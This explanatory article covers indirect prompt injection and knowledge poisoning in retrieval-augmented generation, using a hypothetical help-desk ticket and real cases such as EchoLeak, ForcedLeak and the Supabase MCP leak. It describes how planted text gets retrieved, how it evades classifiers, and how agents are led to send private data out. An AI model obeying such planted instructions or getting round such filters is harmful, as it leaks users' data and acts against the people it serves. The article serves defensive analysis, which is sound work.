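# Retrieved Text as Untrusted Input: Checking Chunks and Checking Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

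## How does text from a ticket or a web page reach the model?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages from a stored collection of documents to help it answer a question. A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out a company's private files. In a RAG system, software searches the collection, called the corpus, for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt with the question. The model then uses both to write an answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit Facebook's AI research team with introducing the method in 2020 to address models' outdated or invented answers.

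Many organisations include text by outsiders in the corpus, such as customer submissions, support tickets and scraped web pages. This text may later become part of a prompt that a model processes for somebody else, and it can contain instructions to the model. An operator can check the user's question or the passages retrieved from the corpus. These are different texts, usually written by different people, so checking one does not cover the other.

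### A help desk with 12,000 chunks

A hypothetical router maker runs a help-desk assistant for its customers. The corpus holds 12,000 chunks, which are short pieces of documents that the system stores and retrieves as single units. Of these, 6,000 come from the company's manuals, 5,000 from past support tickets, and 1,000 from forum pages that a crawler copied. When a user types a question or request, called a query, the assistant retrieves five chunks.

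One of the tickets is a mostly ordinary complaint about a dead router and a slow refund. But the middle of it contains an instruction for AI assistants, not the support staff, to send refund requests to an outside address.

### From the ticket to the index

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from an outside source to a delivered response into six stages. The early stages make up ingestion, which involves collecting, cleaning, splitting and indexing documents before anyone submits a query.

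Collection is usually automatic. The customer fills in a web form, and a support agent replies. After the ticket closes, a nightly job copies it into the corpus, because old tickets contain fixes that the manuals lack. A second job copies new pages from the forum.

Cleaning strips out web-page code, email signatures and duplicates to make the text legible. It doesn't filter out hostile instructions written in grammatical sentences, and it can expose instructions that were hidden. For example, white text on a white background becomes ordinary text once software discards the colours. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that instructions on a web page affected the chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the page hid them from human readers.

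Next the system cuts each document into chunks. Mu and colleagues write that a chunk that is too large blurs its main point, while one that is too small breaks up the meaning. The refund ticket is about 300 words long and fits in a single chunk, so the complaint and the planted sentence stay together.

An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a program can find related passages by measuring the distances between vectors. The system stores each vector in an index with a pointer to the original text. A ticket's vector accurately captures what the ticket is about, such as routers, faults or refunds.

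### From the query to the answer

Some weeks later a different customer asks the assistant how to get a refund for a router that failed under warranty. The system embeds this query too and compares it with the stored chunks. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Q is the query, T is a stored text, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders that turn each of them into a vector. The two encoders may be the same model. Sim is often cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores, the top-k. In many systems a second model, a reranker, reads the leading candidates more closely and reorders them before the final cut.

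A large corpus offers little protection when the retriever selects the top k chunks. Suppose the fifth-best honest chunk for the refund query scores 0.78. A planted chunk that scores 0.80 takes its place as long as no more than four others score higher, whether the corpus has 12,000 chunks or 12 million. For a query about changing a Wi-Fi password, the same chunk might score 0.30 and not be retrieved. An attacker therefore needs text that closely matches the questions they want to hijack, and a complaint about a refund matches refund questions without special effort.

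The system then assembles the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These might tell the model to act as a polite help-desk assistant and to answer from the supplied passages. The five chunks follow, and then the query. If the system prompt is 200 words, each chunk is 300 words and the query is 15 words, the whole prompt is 1,715 words, and the customer typed less than 1% of them.

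Finally, the model generates an answer. If the planted ticket is among the five chunks and the model follows the sentence in it, the customer may read that refund requests go to the outside address. If the assistant can send email, it may forward the request there itself.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. In the system's code, the prompt appears to have separate channels because it is a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user". Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who work with open models, states that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens". It explains that software converts the list into this sequence, usually with control tokens that mark where each message begins and who is supposed to be speaking.

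Developers train models to use the information that the markers carry. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models lists five roles in the order the model should rank them when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Results from a search tool arrive under the tool role, so they have the least authority. But the model only learns this ranking in training, and no separate program enforces it. The ranking also helps only if the developer uses it, and many RAG applications paste the chunks into the user's message, where a stranger's ticket has the same marker as the customer's question.

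The model processes instructions and data with the same machinery, whatever markers surround them. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each token to the others. According to *ASIDE* (2025), a conventional model has to infer from context whether a token is something to execute or something to process. *ASIDE* proposes a modified architecture that sets data tokens apart by transforming their internal representation. Models learn to follow instructions from enormous numbers of examples. A sentence in a ticket that is worded as an instruction resembles those examples, whoever wrote it, so the model may follow it even though the developer wanted the model only to read it.

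Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied what models use to make this inference. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a token's role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only their effect. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct markers in place, the probes classified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers. The result therefore depended on the style of the text, and the markers made almost no difference.

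The same confusion predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an AI agent leak data using planted text. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most.

Commands can reach a model this way, but that doesn't mean it will usually obey them. In a related test, Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against most of the models and in 26% against gpt-oss-20b. When they added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. The newest models in the paper belong to OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so results may differ for current models. Still, the gap suggests that a low success rate for crude attacks is weak evidence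 that careful ones will fail.

Developers can put delimiters around the chunks or add a warning that what follows is reference material, but the warning is itself more text in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

### How the attacks got their names

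In September 2022 the researcher Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text but instead followed an instruction in it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and vulnerable software runs them. Both attacks exploit software that joins trusted and untrusted text into one string.

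Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but wrote in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the comparison with SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI to explain what goes wrong when data and instructions share a channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete cure. The two positions are compatible, since the cause is similar but no such cure exists yet.

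In direct prompt injection, the user types hostile instructions into the query, such as an order for the help-desk assistant to reveal its system prompt. Indirect prompt injection occurs when an attacker places hostile instructions in content that the system later fetches for someone else, as with the sentence in the router ticket. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in 2023, when most work assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

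Knowledge poisoning means adding text to a corpus so that the system gives false or attacker-chosen answers, with or without instructions in the text. A forum post that gives the wrong refund address but contains no instructions would qualify. Unlike training-data poisoning, knowledge poisoning doesn't change the model's weights. According to Zou and colleagues, the retriever must select the poisoned text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. They tested this on a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts, adding five malicious texts for each target question, and assumed the attacker could neither inspect nor query the retriever. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

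The categories overlap. Xu and colleagues count several attacks that carry instructions as poisoning, because the attacker's first step is to get text into the corpus. The router ticket is also poisoning in that sense. The distinction still matters for detection, because a detector that looks for instructions could flag the ticket but would miss the false forum post, which contains none.

### What the attacker can do

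A threat model states what a defence assumes an attacker can do. Here the attacker can submit a ticket or publish a page that the crawler will copy, but cannot change the model, the system prompt or another user's query. NIST calls this resource control, the ability to modify material that a model takes in while running, without control of the model or its training data.

Most customers of the router maker have these modest powers. The attacker does not know which other chunks are in the corpus, cannot control which four are retrieved with the planted one, and cannot choose when somebody will ask about refunds. The attacker can also open the help-desk chat as an ordinary customer, but an instruction typed there is a direct injection and goes into the attacker's own session. An employee who tampers with the manuals would have more power. Zou and colleagues allow for such insiders, but the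 help-desk example leaves them out and treats the 6,000 manual chunks as the company's own work.

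## Why should text from a company's own index count as untrusted?

The router maker runs the index, so everything in it can look like company material. *RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) describes a "trust paradox" in which developers treat the user's query as untrusted input but implicitly trust the retrieved text, although both enter the same prompt. At the help desk, this means treating a customer's refund question as untrusted while trusting a stranger's ticket that supplies part of the answer.

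Untrusted text has no authority to instruct the model, and nobody should assume it is safe or true. It isn't necessarily hostile, and most tickets are honest.

### Storage does not change the author

The first reason to distrust indexed text is that the people who wrote it may have no authority to instruct the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats the source's lack of legitimate authority to direct the system as the distinguishing feature of indirect prompt injection. A customer who files a ticket may describe a fault and ask for a refund, but has no authority over how the assistant handles other people's refunds. The customer doesn't gain that authority when a nightly job copies the ticket into the corpus.

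David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same principle in a programming framework that tracks which sources have influenced a computation. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's ticket could do only what the company would let the stranger do, so it couldn't forward other customers' emails.

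Several recent designs for AI agents would still treat a ticket as untrusted after the company's software has cleaned, split and perhaps summarised it. In *SPA* (2026), a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. *Trident* (2026) treats whatever an agent wrote during earlier tasks as untrusted at the start of a later one, so that an attacker's influence can't come back as trusted input. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) adds that the system must record a text's origin from the channel it arrived through and never infer it from the content, because an attacker could write "official company notice" at the top of a ticket.

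Provenance, the record of who wrote a text and how it entered the corpus, can show that a customer wrote a ticket but not whether the ticket is accurate. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an attacker who is a lawful publisher in a catalogue from which an AI agent makes selections. The platform records the publisher's identity correctly, so a check on origin finds nothing wrong.

### Retrieval removes the signs of authorship

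In the ticketing software, a refund ticket shows the customer's name, the date and a line between the customer's message and the staff reply. The ticket's chunk in the index may have none of these. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, vector databases often optimise for similarity of meaning and carry little information about trust. Unless the operator adds that information, a paragraph from a manual and a paragraph from a ticket look alike in the prompt. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) argues that models often treat both as trusted by default because they come through the system's own retrieval path.

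Models don't always use provenance well even when they have it. *LaunderBench* (2026) had models read five pages about an invented claim and judge how firmly to state it. In one set of tests, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, presented between 13 and 21 of 30 weakly sourced claims as established. Anthropic's Opus made no such errors and still accepted most of the well-supported claims. Showing the citations between pages barely helped GPT-4o-mini, but stating the source type explicitly eliminated the errors in every model tested this way. A plain label such as "customer message, unverified" therefore seems worth the few extra tokens, at least for judging claims. The experiment did not test whether a label stops a model from following a planted command.

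Such labels can also get lost when text is passed on or summarised. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies cases where one AI agent passes a claim to another without the note that nobody has verified it. A RAG system that summarises old tickets before indexing them could lose the note in the same way.

### One ticket can reach many customers

Unlike an instruction typed into the chat, a planted chunk affects every user whose query retrieves it. Suppose the help desk handles 1,000 queries a day, 2% of them about refunds, and the planted ticket ranks in the top five results for half of those. That single ticket then enters ten customers' prompts a day, or 300 in a month.

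The delay also makes the attack harder to trace. By the time a customer complains about a strange answer, the ticket that caused it may be months old, and the chat log from the day of the answer contains only a harmless question.

### Stored injection in web applications

Web developers know this pattern from stored cross-site scripting. An attacker saves a script in something like a forum comment, the site later sends it to everyone who opens the page, and their browsers run it. *Testing for Stored Cross site scripting (OTG-INPVAL-002)*, part of a testing guide from the web security nonprofit OWASP, calls this the most dangerous kind of cross-site scripting.

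Second-order injection in databases is a closer parallel. PortSwigger's *SQL injection*, a tutorial from a maker of security-testing tools, describes how an application first stores a user's input safely. Later, while handling a different request, the application fetches the input and pastes it into a database command, because the developer "wrongly deems it to be trusted". The refund ticket is similarly harmless in the corpus until another customer's query brings it into a prompt.

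The comparison does not extend to the defences. Databases have parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart. Websites can encode special characters so that a browser displays a script instead of running it. Both methods work because SQL and web pages have formal grammars, which define exactly where data ends and code begins.

Natural language has no clear boundary between instructions and data. "Send refund requests to this address" is useful information in a manual but an attack in a stranger's support ticket, and nothing in the wording shows which it is.

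Even in SQL, parameters don't cover every case. PortSwigger notes that they can't be used for table or column names, so programmers who let users choose those can keep a list of permitted values instead. A help desk can't use this method because it can't list every sentence a customer may write.

### Why the label belongs on the chunk

Many documents have more than one author. A staff member's ticket may quote a customer at length, and a carefully edited wiki page may include two paragraphs pasted from a website. If the company gives the whole wiki page one trust label, it must either trust the pasted paragraphs or distrust everything around them. If it labels each chunk, it can distrust one or two chunks and keep the rest.

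A single chunk can also mix trusted and untrusted text, like the 300-word refund ticket with its staff reply. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual rule for a scheme with two labels, under which anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) label data more finely in a memory system for AI agents. The system records the channel of each sentence and gives a claim extracted from several inputs the lowest authority among them.

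Labelling parts of a record separately only helps if the system also records where each part came from. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that if every field inherits the label of the whole record, labelling the fields achieves nothing. The help desk's nightly job would therefore have to export the customer's message and the staff reply separately. Pasted text is harder to label because the wiki software records who saved the page, not who wrote each paragraph. If a stranger wrote two of the paragraphs, only the employee who saved the page can mark them.

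### How often does outside text reach the prompt?

Half of the help desk's 12,000 chunks come from tickets and forum pages. If the system drew five chunks at random, the chance that all five came from the manuals would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. At least one chunk by an outsider would therefore appear with probability

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

or about 97% of the time. If outsiders had written only a tenth of the corpus, the figure would still be 41%.

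Real retrieval picks chunks that match the query rather than drawing them at random. A question about the reset button may bring back five manual chunks, and a question about a late refund may bring back five tickets. Attackers also write text to match particular queries, so a planted chunk can appear far more often than you would expect from its share of the corpus.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this in an agent's memory that is searched by similarity, much as a RAG system searches its corpus. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short false exchanges that reused the question's key words, and Karunanidhi added them to about 250 genuine ones. The system retrieved 15 exchanges per question, and false ones filled three of those places. A random draw would have included at least one false exchange about 17% of the time, but a false one ranked first for every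 question. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%, although nobody had tuned the wording against the search software.

### The case for trusting the index

Outsiders can't add text to some corpora. If a hospital's pharmacists write and review every page of a drug guide, a stranger can't plant a chunk by filing a ticket. RAND's *Data Provenance* recommends trust filters to help ensure that a RAG system uses only vetted documents. The software company Red Hat tells developers to treat retrieved content as hostile data unless it is explicitly curated.

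Review reduces the risk but doesn't make a corpus reliable. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) notes that even PubMed, a widely used medical database, contains fraudulent publications. This is evidence only of false content. A closed corpus is much better at keeping out planted commands.

Checks also take time. *A Practical Security Architecture for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, one practitioner's account of client projects, reports that a small classifier model takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per chunk. Checking five chunks in turn could delay an answer by a second. One client's team switched its classifier off after a week because of the delay and the number of false alarms.

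The most serious objection is that treating indexed text as untrusted can exclude text that users need. Karunanidhi tested a ranking rule that added a bonus for trusted sources to each item's similarity score. The original bonus was too small to stop the planted text, but with a much larger one, untrusted text almost never ranked, however relevant it was. When Karunanidhi labelled all the genuine evidence as untrusted and planted nothing, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

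That was a deliberate worst case, but the help desk is close to it. The company indexes old tickets for the fixes in them, so a rule that keeps tickets out of the top five also keeps out those fixes.

Untrusted labels can also accumulate as outputs become inputs. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They simulated groups of agents in many arrangements and found that better design reduced the resulting loss of usefulness but couldn't eliminate it. They conclude that such systems also need controlled ways to remove a label.

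### Text without authority can still be useful

These losses come mainly from excluding untrusted text or blocking whatever it touches, and the argument from authorship doesn't require a help desk to exclude anything. A ticket that reports dropped connections after a firmware update may be true, and the assistant can pass it on as one customer's report. But it shouldn't obey an order in the ticket or present the customer's opinion as company policy. Karunanidhi makes a similar point about labels, which mark the channel a text came through and don't show whether an untrusted or internal text is accurate.

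Li and colleagues turn this distinction into a rule. They rank claims from least to most binding on the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule, permission. A claim counts at its own level or at the highest level its source may establish, whichever is lower. A web page can establish only descriptions. If a page states that the agent may share customer data, the agent can report that the page contains this statement but can't treat it as permission.

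They compared this with other defences on a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories. With GPT-5.6-terra as the underlying model, attacks succeeded in 26.7% of cases without a defence, 2.6% with their system and 2.7% with Louck's stricter design. But when users had explicitly asked the agent to remember something, it later gave the right content 86.3% of the time under the graded rule and 9.6% under the stricter design. Li and colleagues were testing their own system, and an agent's memory differs from a help-desk corpus, but the gap suggests that when distrust stops a system from using legitimate content, all-or-nothing rules are responsible for much of the loss.

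A company can start with fewer levels, such as the three Red Hat gives as examples: "untrusted external", "internal but user-generated" and "curated policy". At the help desk, customer messages and forum pages would be external, staff replies would be internal, and the published refund terms would be curated. Whether an agent may use a piece of text can also depend on what it uses the text for. In an example from *Trident*, an agent may take the payment amount from an untrusted invoice, up to a cap, but must take the recipient's account from the company's own vendor record.

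### Does it have to be every chunk?

The 6,000 manual chunks are the hardest to justify treating as untrusted, since the company wrote them. The system loses little by denying them authority to instruct the model, because the developer's instructions belong in the system prompt and a manual only has to supply facts. This also protects against mistakes about where text came from. PortSwigger warns programmers not to decide case by case which data to trust, because they can easily misjudge its origin and later changes to other code can contaminate a clean source. For example, next year's manual might include an appendix of tips from the forum and still be listed as a trusted source.

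Sometimes the assistant must follow a document, such as a refund policy that requires large claims to go to a supervisor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a controlled exception called endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The company could endorse one version of the refund policy for refund decisions and continue to treat every other chunk as untrusted.

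Treating every chunk with equal suspicion is harder to justify. A manual that only three technical writers can edit needs less inspection than text from a web form open to anyone, and in a truly closed corpus, running a classifier on every chunk may not be worth the delay. The help desk can focus most of its checks on tickets and forum pages, as long as it checks any chunk with no recorded source just as closely.

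## Has this happened with real tickets, web forms and web pages?

The router ticket is invented, but researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on real business products. They planted text in a support ticket, a public web form, an email and an uploaded file, and in each case an AI assistant could then leak private data. Most of the evidence about people planting such text for their own purposes, rather than to demonstrate an attack, comes from scans of the public web, which have found thousands of examples, most of them crude.

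### Tickets and forms that an agent reads directly

Supabase hosts databases for software developers. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis described an attack through Supabase's MCP server, a connector that lets an AI assistant query and change a database. Willison summarises the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions, and a developer later asks Cursor, an AI coding tool, to list the latest tickets. The assistant's access bypasses the database's rules about who may read which rows. If it follows the planted instructions, it copies a private table of integration tokens, which work like passwords between programs, and posts them in the ticket as a new message that the attacker can read.

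Supabase's documentation recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from posting the tokens. Willison thought the risk was enormous even in that mode and urged the company to warn users more explicitly.

In this attack, the assistant fetched the tickets with a database query, not from a RAG index, so the planted text did not have to resemble anyone's question. A request for the latest tickets returns a new ticket whatever it contains, so the attacker's job is easier than at the router maker's help desk.

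Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, had a similar weakness, which became public in September 2025. Noma Security discovered it, named it ForcedLeak and reported it on July 28. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. The attacker only had to enter instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, which companies use to collect enquiries from possible customers on their websites. Salesforce stored the enquiry as a customer record. When an employee later asked the agent about it, the agent could follow the instructions and send other customer data to an outside address. Here too the agent read a record directly and did not search an index of chunks.

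Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A company spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. These measures can stop a leak even if the agent still follows an instruction in a form.

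Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent, works across Jira, where companies track tasks and tickets, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. In the 2026 attack described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address and then open that address. The attacker can read the data in the website's logs, while the user sees only an ordinary list of suggested changes.

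Switching off web search for the whole organisation did not prevent this, because Rovo could still use the tool that opens web addresses. PromptArmor's demonstration used an upload, but the company notes that a support ticket from outside the organisation could carry the same instructions. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on May 23. The attack still worked when PromptArmor published its account more than two months later.

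In all three cases the planted text reached the model without going through a similarity search. A company that checked only the chunks from its search index would have missed it, so the same checks also need to cover records an agent opens with a tool and files users upload.

### An email that Copilot retrieved

The real case most like the router ticket is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chat messages. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes it as a RAG-based chatbot. Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that anyone who could email an employee could plant instructions for Copilot. The employee triggered the attack by asking Copilot an ordinary question, without clicking anything.

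The attacker first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's retrieval system, so the team assumed it used a vector index like the help desk's. In such an index, an email about one subject would match only a few questions. The team therefore wrote a long email that the system would probably split into chunks, and repeated the instructions under headings about workplace subjects, such as staff training and leave. Each chunk gave the email another chance to rank among the top results. In the team's tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

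The email also had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, which are supposed to stop prompt injections before they reach the model. It got past them by addressing its instructions to the employee and never mentioning AI. Ravia writes that this made it hard, though not impossible, to detect, since business emails often contain instructions for their recipients. The router ticket would be easier to catch because it addresses AI assistants.

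The instructions also told Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private information in the image's web address. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information out. Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers and limited the sites that could supply images. But the team found a way of writing links that Microsoft's link removal missed, and a Microsoft Teams address on the permitted list that would pass the request to an outside server.

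Anything in Copilot's prompt could leak this way, including the conversation so far and any files it had retrieved. The attacker could also use the email to instruct Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee might never learn which message caused the leak. Ravia calls this kind of attack an "LLM scope violation", because text from someone outside the organisation makes the model use private data that that person has no right to see.

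Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first real-world exploit of its kind in the subtitle of *EchoLeak*, but "real-world" means that the attack worked on a product in use. Aim Labs develops protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger, and Microsoft's patch is better evidence than Aim Labs' own account that the flaw was real.

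### How common are planted instructions on the web?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions that people had already planted in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Software and human reviewers then sorted the 27,860 matches and confirmed only 12,075 as injections. Tutorials and articles about prompt injection often contain the same phrases, as do code examples.

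The researchers added examples from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan computers connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. The Common Crawl portion contained 9,676 affected pages, or about one in every 124,000 addresses. This portion gives a better idea of how common injections are, because the researchers searched the other two services specifically for them.

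Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl portion. Another 17.6% were in material other people supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in user comments. All of these authors are outsiders to a company that crawls other people's websites. A company that indexes only its own site needs to worry mainly about the last two groups.

The comments are most like the forum posts in the help desk's corpus, and the researchers found just 220 injections in them, on 127 pages. Support tickets are harder to assess because most are behind a login, and Common Crawl has little content that requires one.

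Few of the people who wrote these injections seem to have wanted to steal anything. In the full collection, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually with instructions to produce junk such as random numbers. There were 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 meant to make bots reveal themselves. Only 13 were meant to obtain secret data. Some injections had more than one of these purposes.

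The wording was also repetitive. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and nearly all of them told the model outright to abandon its task. This may not make injections easy to filter, because the search could find only the kinds of phrases that the researchers already knew. The search would probably have missed an email like the one in EchoLeak. The team describes its count as a lower bound because it also misses disguised instructions, other languages and text inside images.

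The injections often stayed online for a long time. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. A crawler that collects a page every few months could therefore keep bringing the same text back into a corpus after somebody has removed it from there.

Google's security researchers ran a similar scan. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande describe an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", many of them in research papers and educational posts about injection. They used Google's language model Gemini and human reviewers to remove these. According to SecurityWeek, the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks.

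The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google gave no estimate of how common injections were across the web, so we can't tell from the 32% how large the problem was to begin with. Google also left out social media, where others had reported injections.

### What happens when a page becomes plain text?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections they had found. They chose 100 different injections, each on its own page, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

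| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, while the medium, large and closed-source groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Some models noticed the injection and warned about it, but in six trials a model recognised the injection and still followed it.

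The researchers think the page's structure helps a model recognise text that is out of place. HTML can show that a sentence is in a comment or is styled to be invisible. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the same sentence looks like part of the article.

Failed runs explain some of the difference, because HTML and raw responses are long and some models ran out of room for them. Excluding these runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. The structured snapshots also had a low rate, though few of their runs failed. The comparison is still imperfect because the formats do not contain exactly the same text. Headers, for example, are part of the raw response but not of the page's text.

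This matters for RAG because ingestion usually flattens pages to text. Flattening removes many injections, because about 70% of those in the study were in parts of a page that browsers never display and typical text extractors ignore, such as headers, comments and metadata.

The other 30% were in ordinary page elements, which an extractor keeps. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 of these injections hidden from readers and 236 in plain view. Most of the rest had disappeared. Common ways of hiding the text were giving it almost the same colour as the background, covering it with something else or making it tiny. Cleaning turns such text into ordinary words, so the ingestion software should find and remove it while it still has the original page.

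Putting raw HTML in the prompt would be a poor alternative. The code takes up space, and the failures in the table show what can happen when a model runs out of space in its prompt. Raw HTML also would not help with support tickets, because a ticket's author does not need to hide anything if staff rarely reread old tickets.

The 3.9% rate does not predict how often a RAG system would obey a planted instruction. The models in the study received every page, while a RAG system answering a question about routers might never retrieve a page with instructions to produce random numbers. But someone attacking a help desk can write about refunds so that the text is retrieved, and can word the instructions carefully. Careful wording made a large difference in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

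The average also combines 100 different injections, some of which might nearly always work against a particular model while others almost always fail. If the router maker's planted ticket nearly always worked, most of the 300 prompts that contained it each month could produce a bad answer.

### Signs of criminal use

Some of the injections on public pages were clearly attempts at crime. Google found a small number meant to make an AI system send data to whoever wrote the injection. One was designed to obtain a computer's password file and the private keys used to log in to other machines, as Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 injections meant to make an agent run commands, including some that would delete a database. Customer-support agents were among the main targets of these commands and of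 requests for secrets, which the researchers think is because such agents are often connected to customer data and internal systems.

Security companies have also reported real attacks. In 2026 Palo Alto Networks described injections on live websites, where attackers had disguised the instructions or made the page generate them as it loaded. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week as Google.

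A scan of web pages can find planted text but cannot show whether an agent read it and did any harm. As of April 2026, Google's researchers had also seen few advanced attacks of the kind that security researchers published in 2025, and they concluded that attackers were not yet using those methods on a large scale. The four product demonstrations show that a more skilled attacker would have had something to gain.

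### Why do experts and incident records disagree?

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranking of security risks in software that uses large language models. Practitioners voted prompt injection the most serious risk, and it stayed at the top of the list. This category covers both direct and indirect injection.

For this edition, OWASP also compared the vote with incident records. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on those records alone, but it remained first because the vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

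OWASP's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes the gap to good defences: "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells security-testing software, goes further, treating the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

This is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if few people were attempting serious attacks. Google's scan gives some support to that explanation. If defences were holding back many skilled attackers, you might expect more advanced attempts on public pages, although a search for known patterns could miss the most careful ones. EchoLeak got past several of Microsoft's defences, so even a large company's protection was weaker than the low count might suggest.

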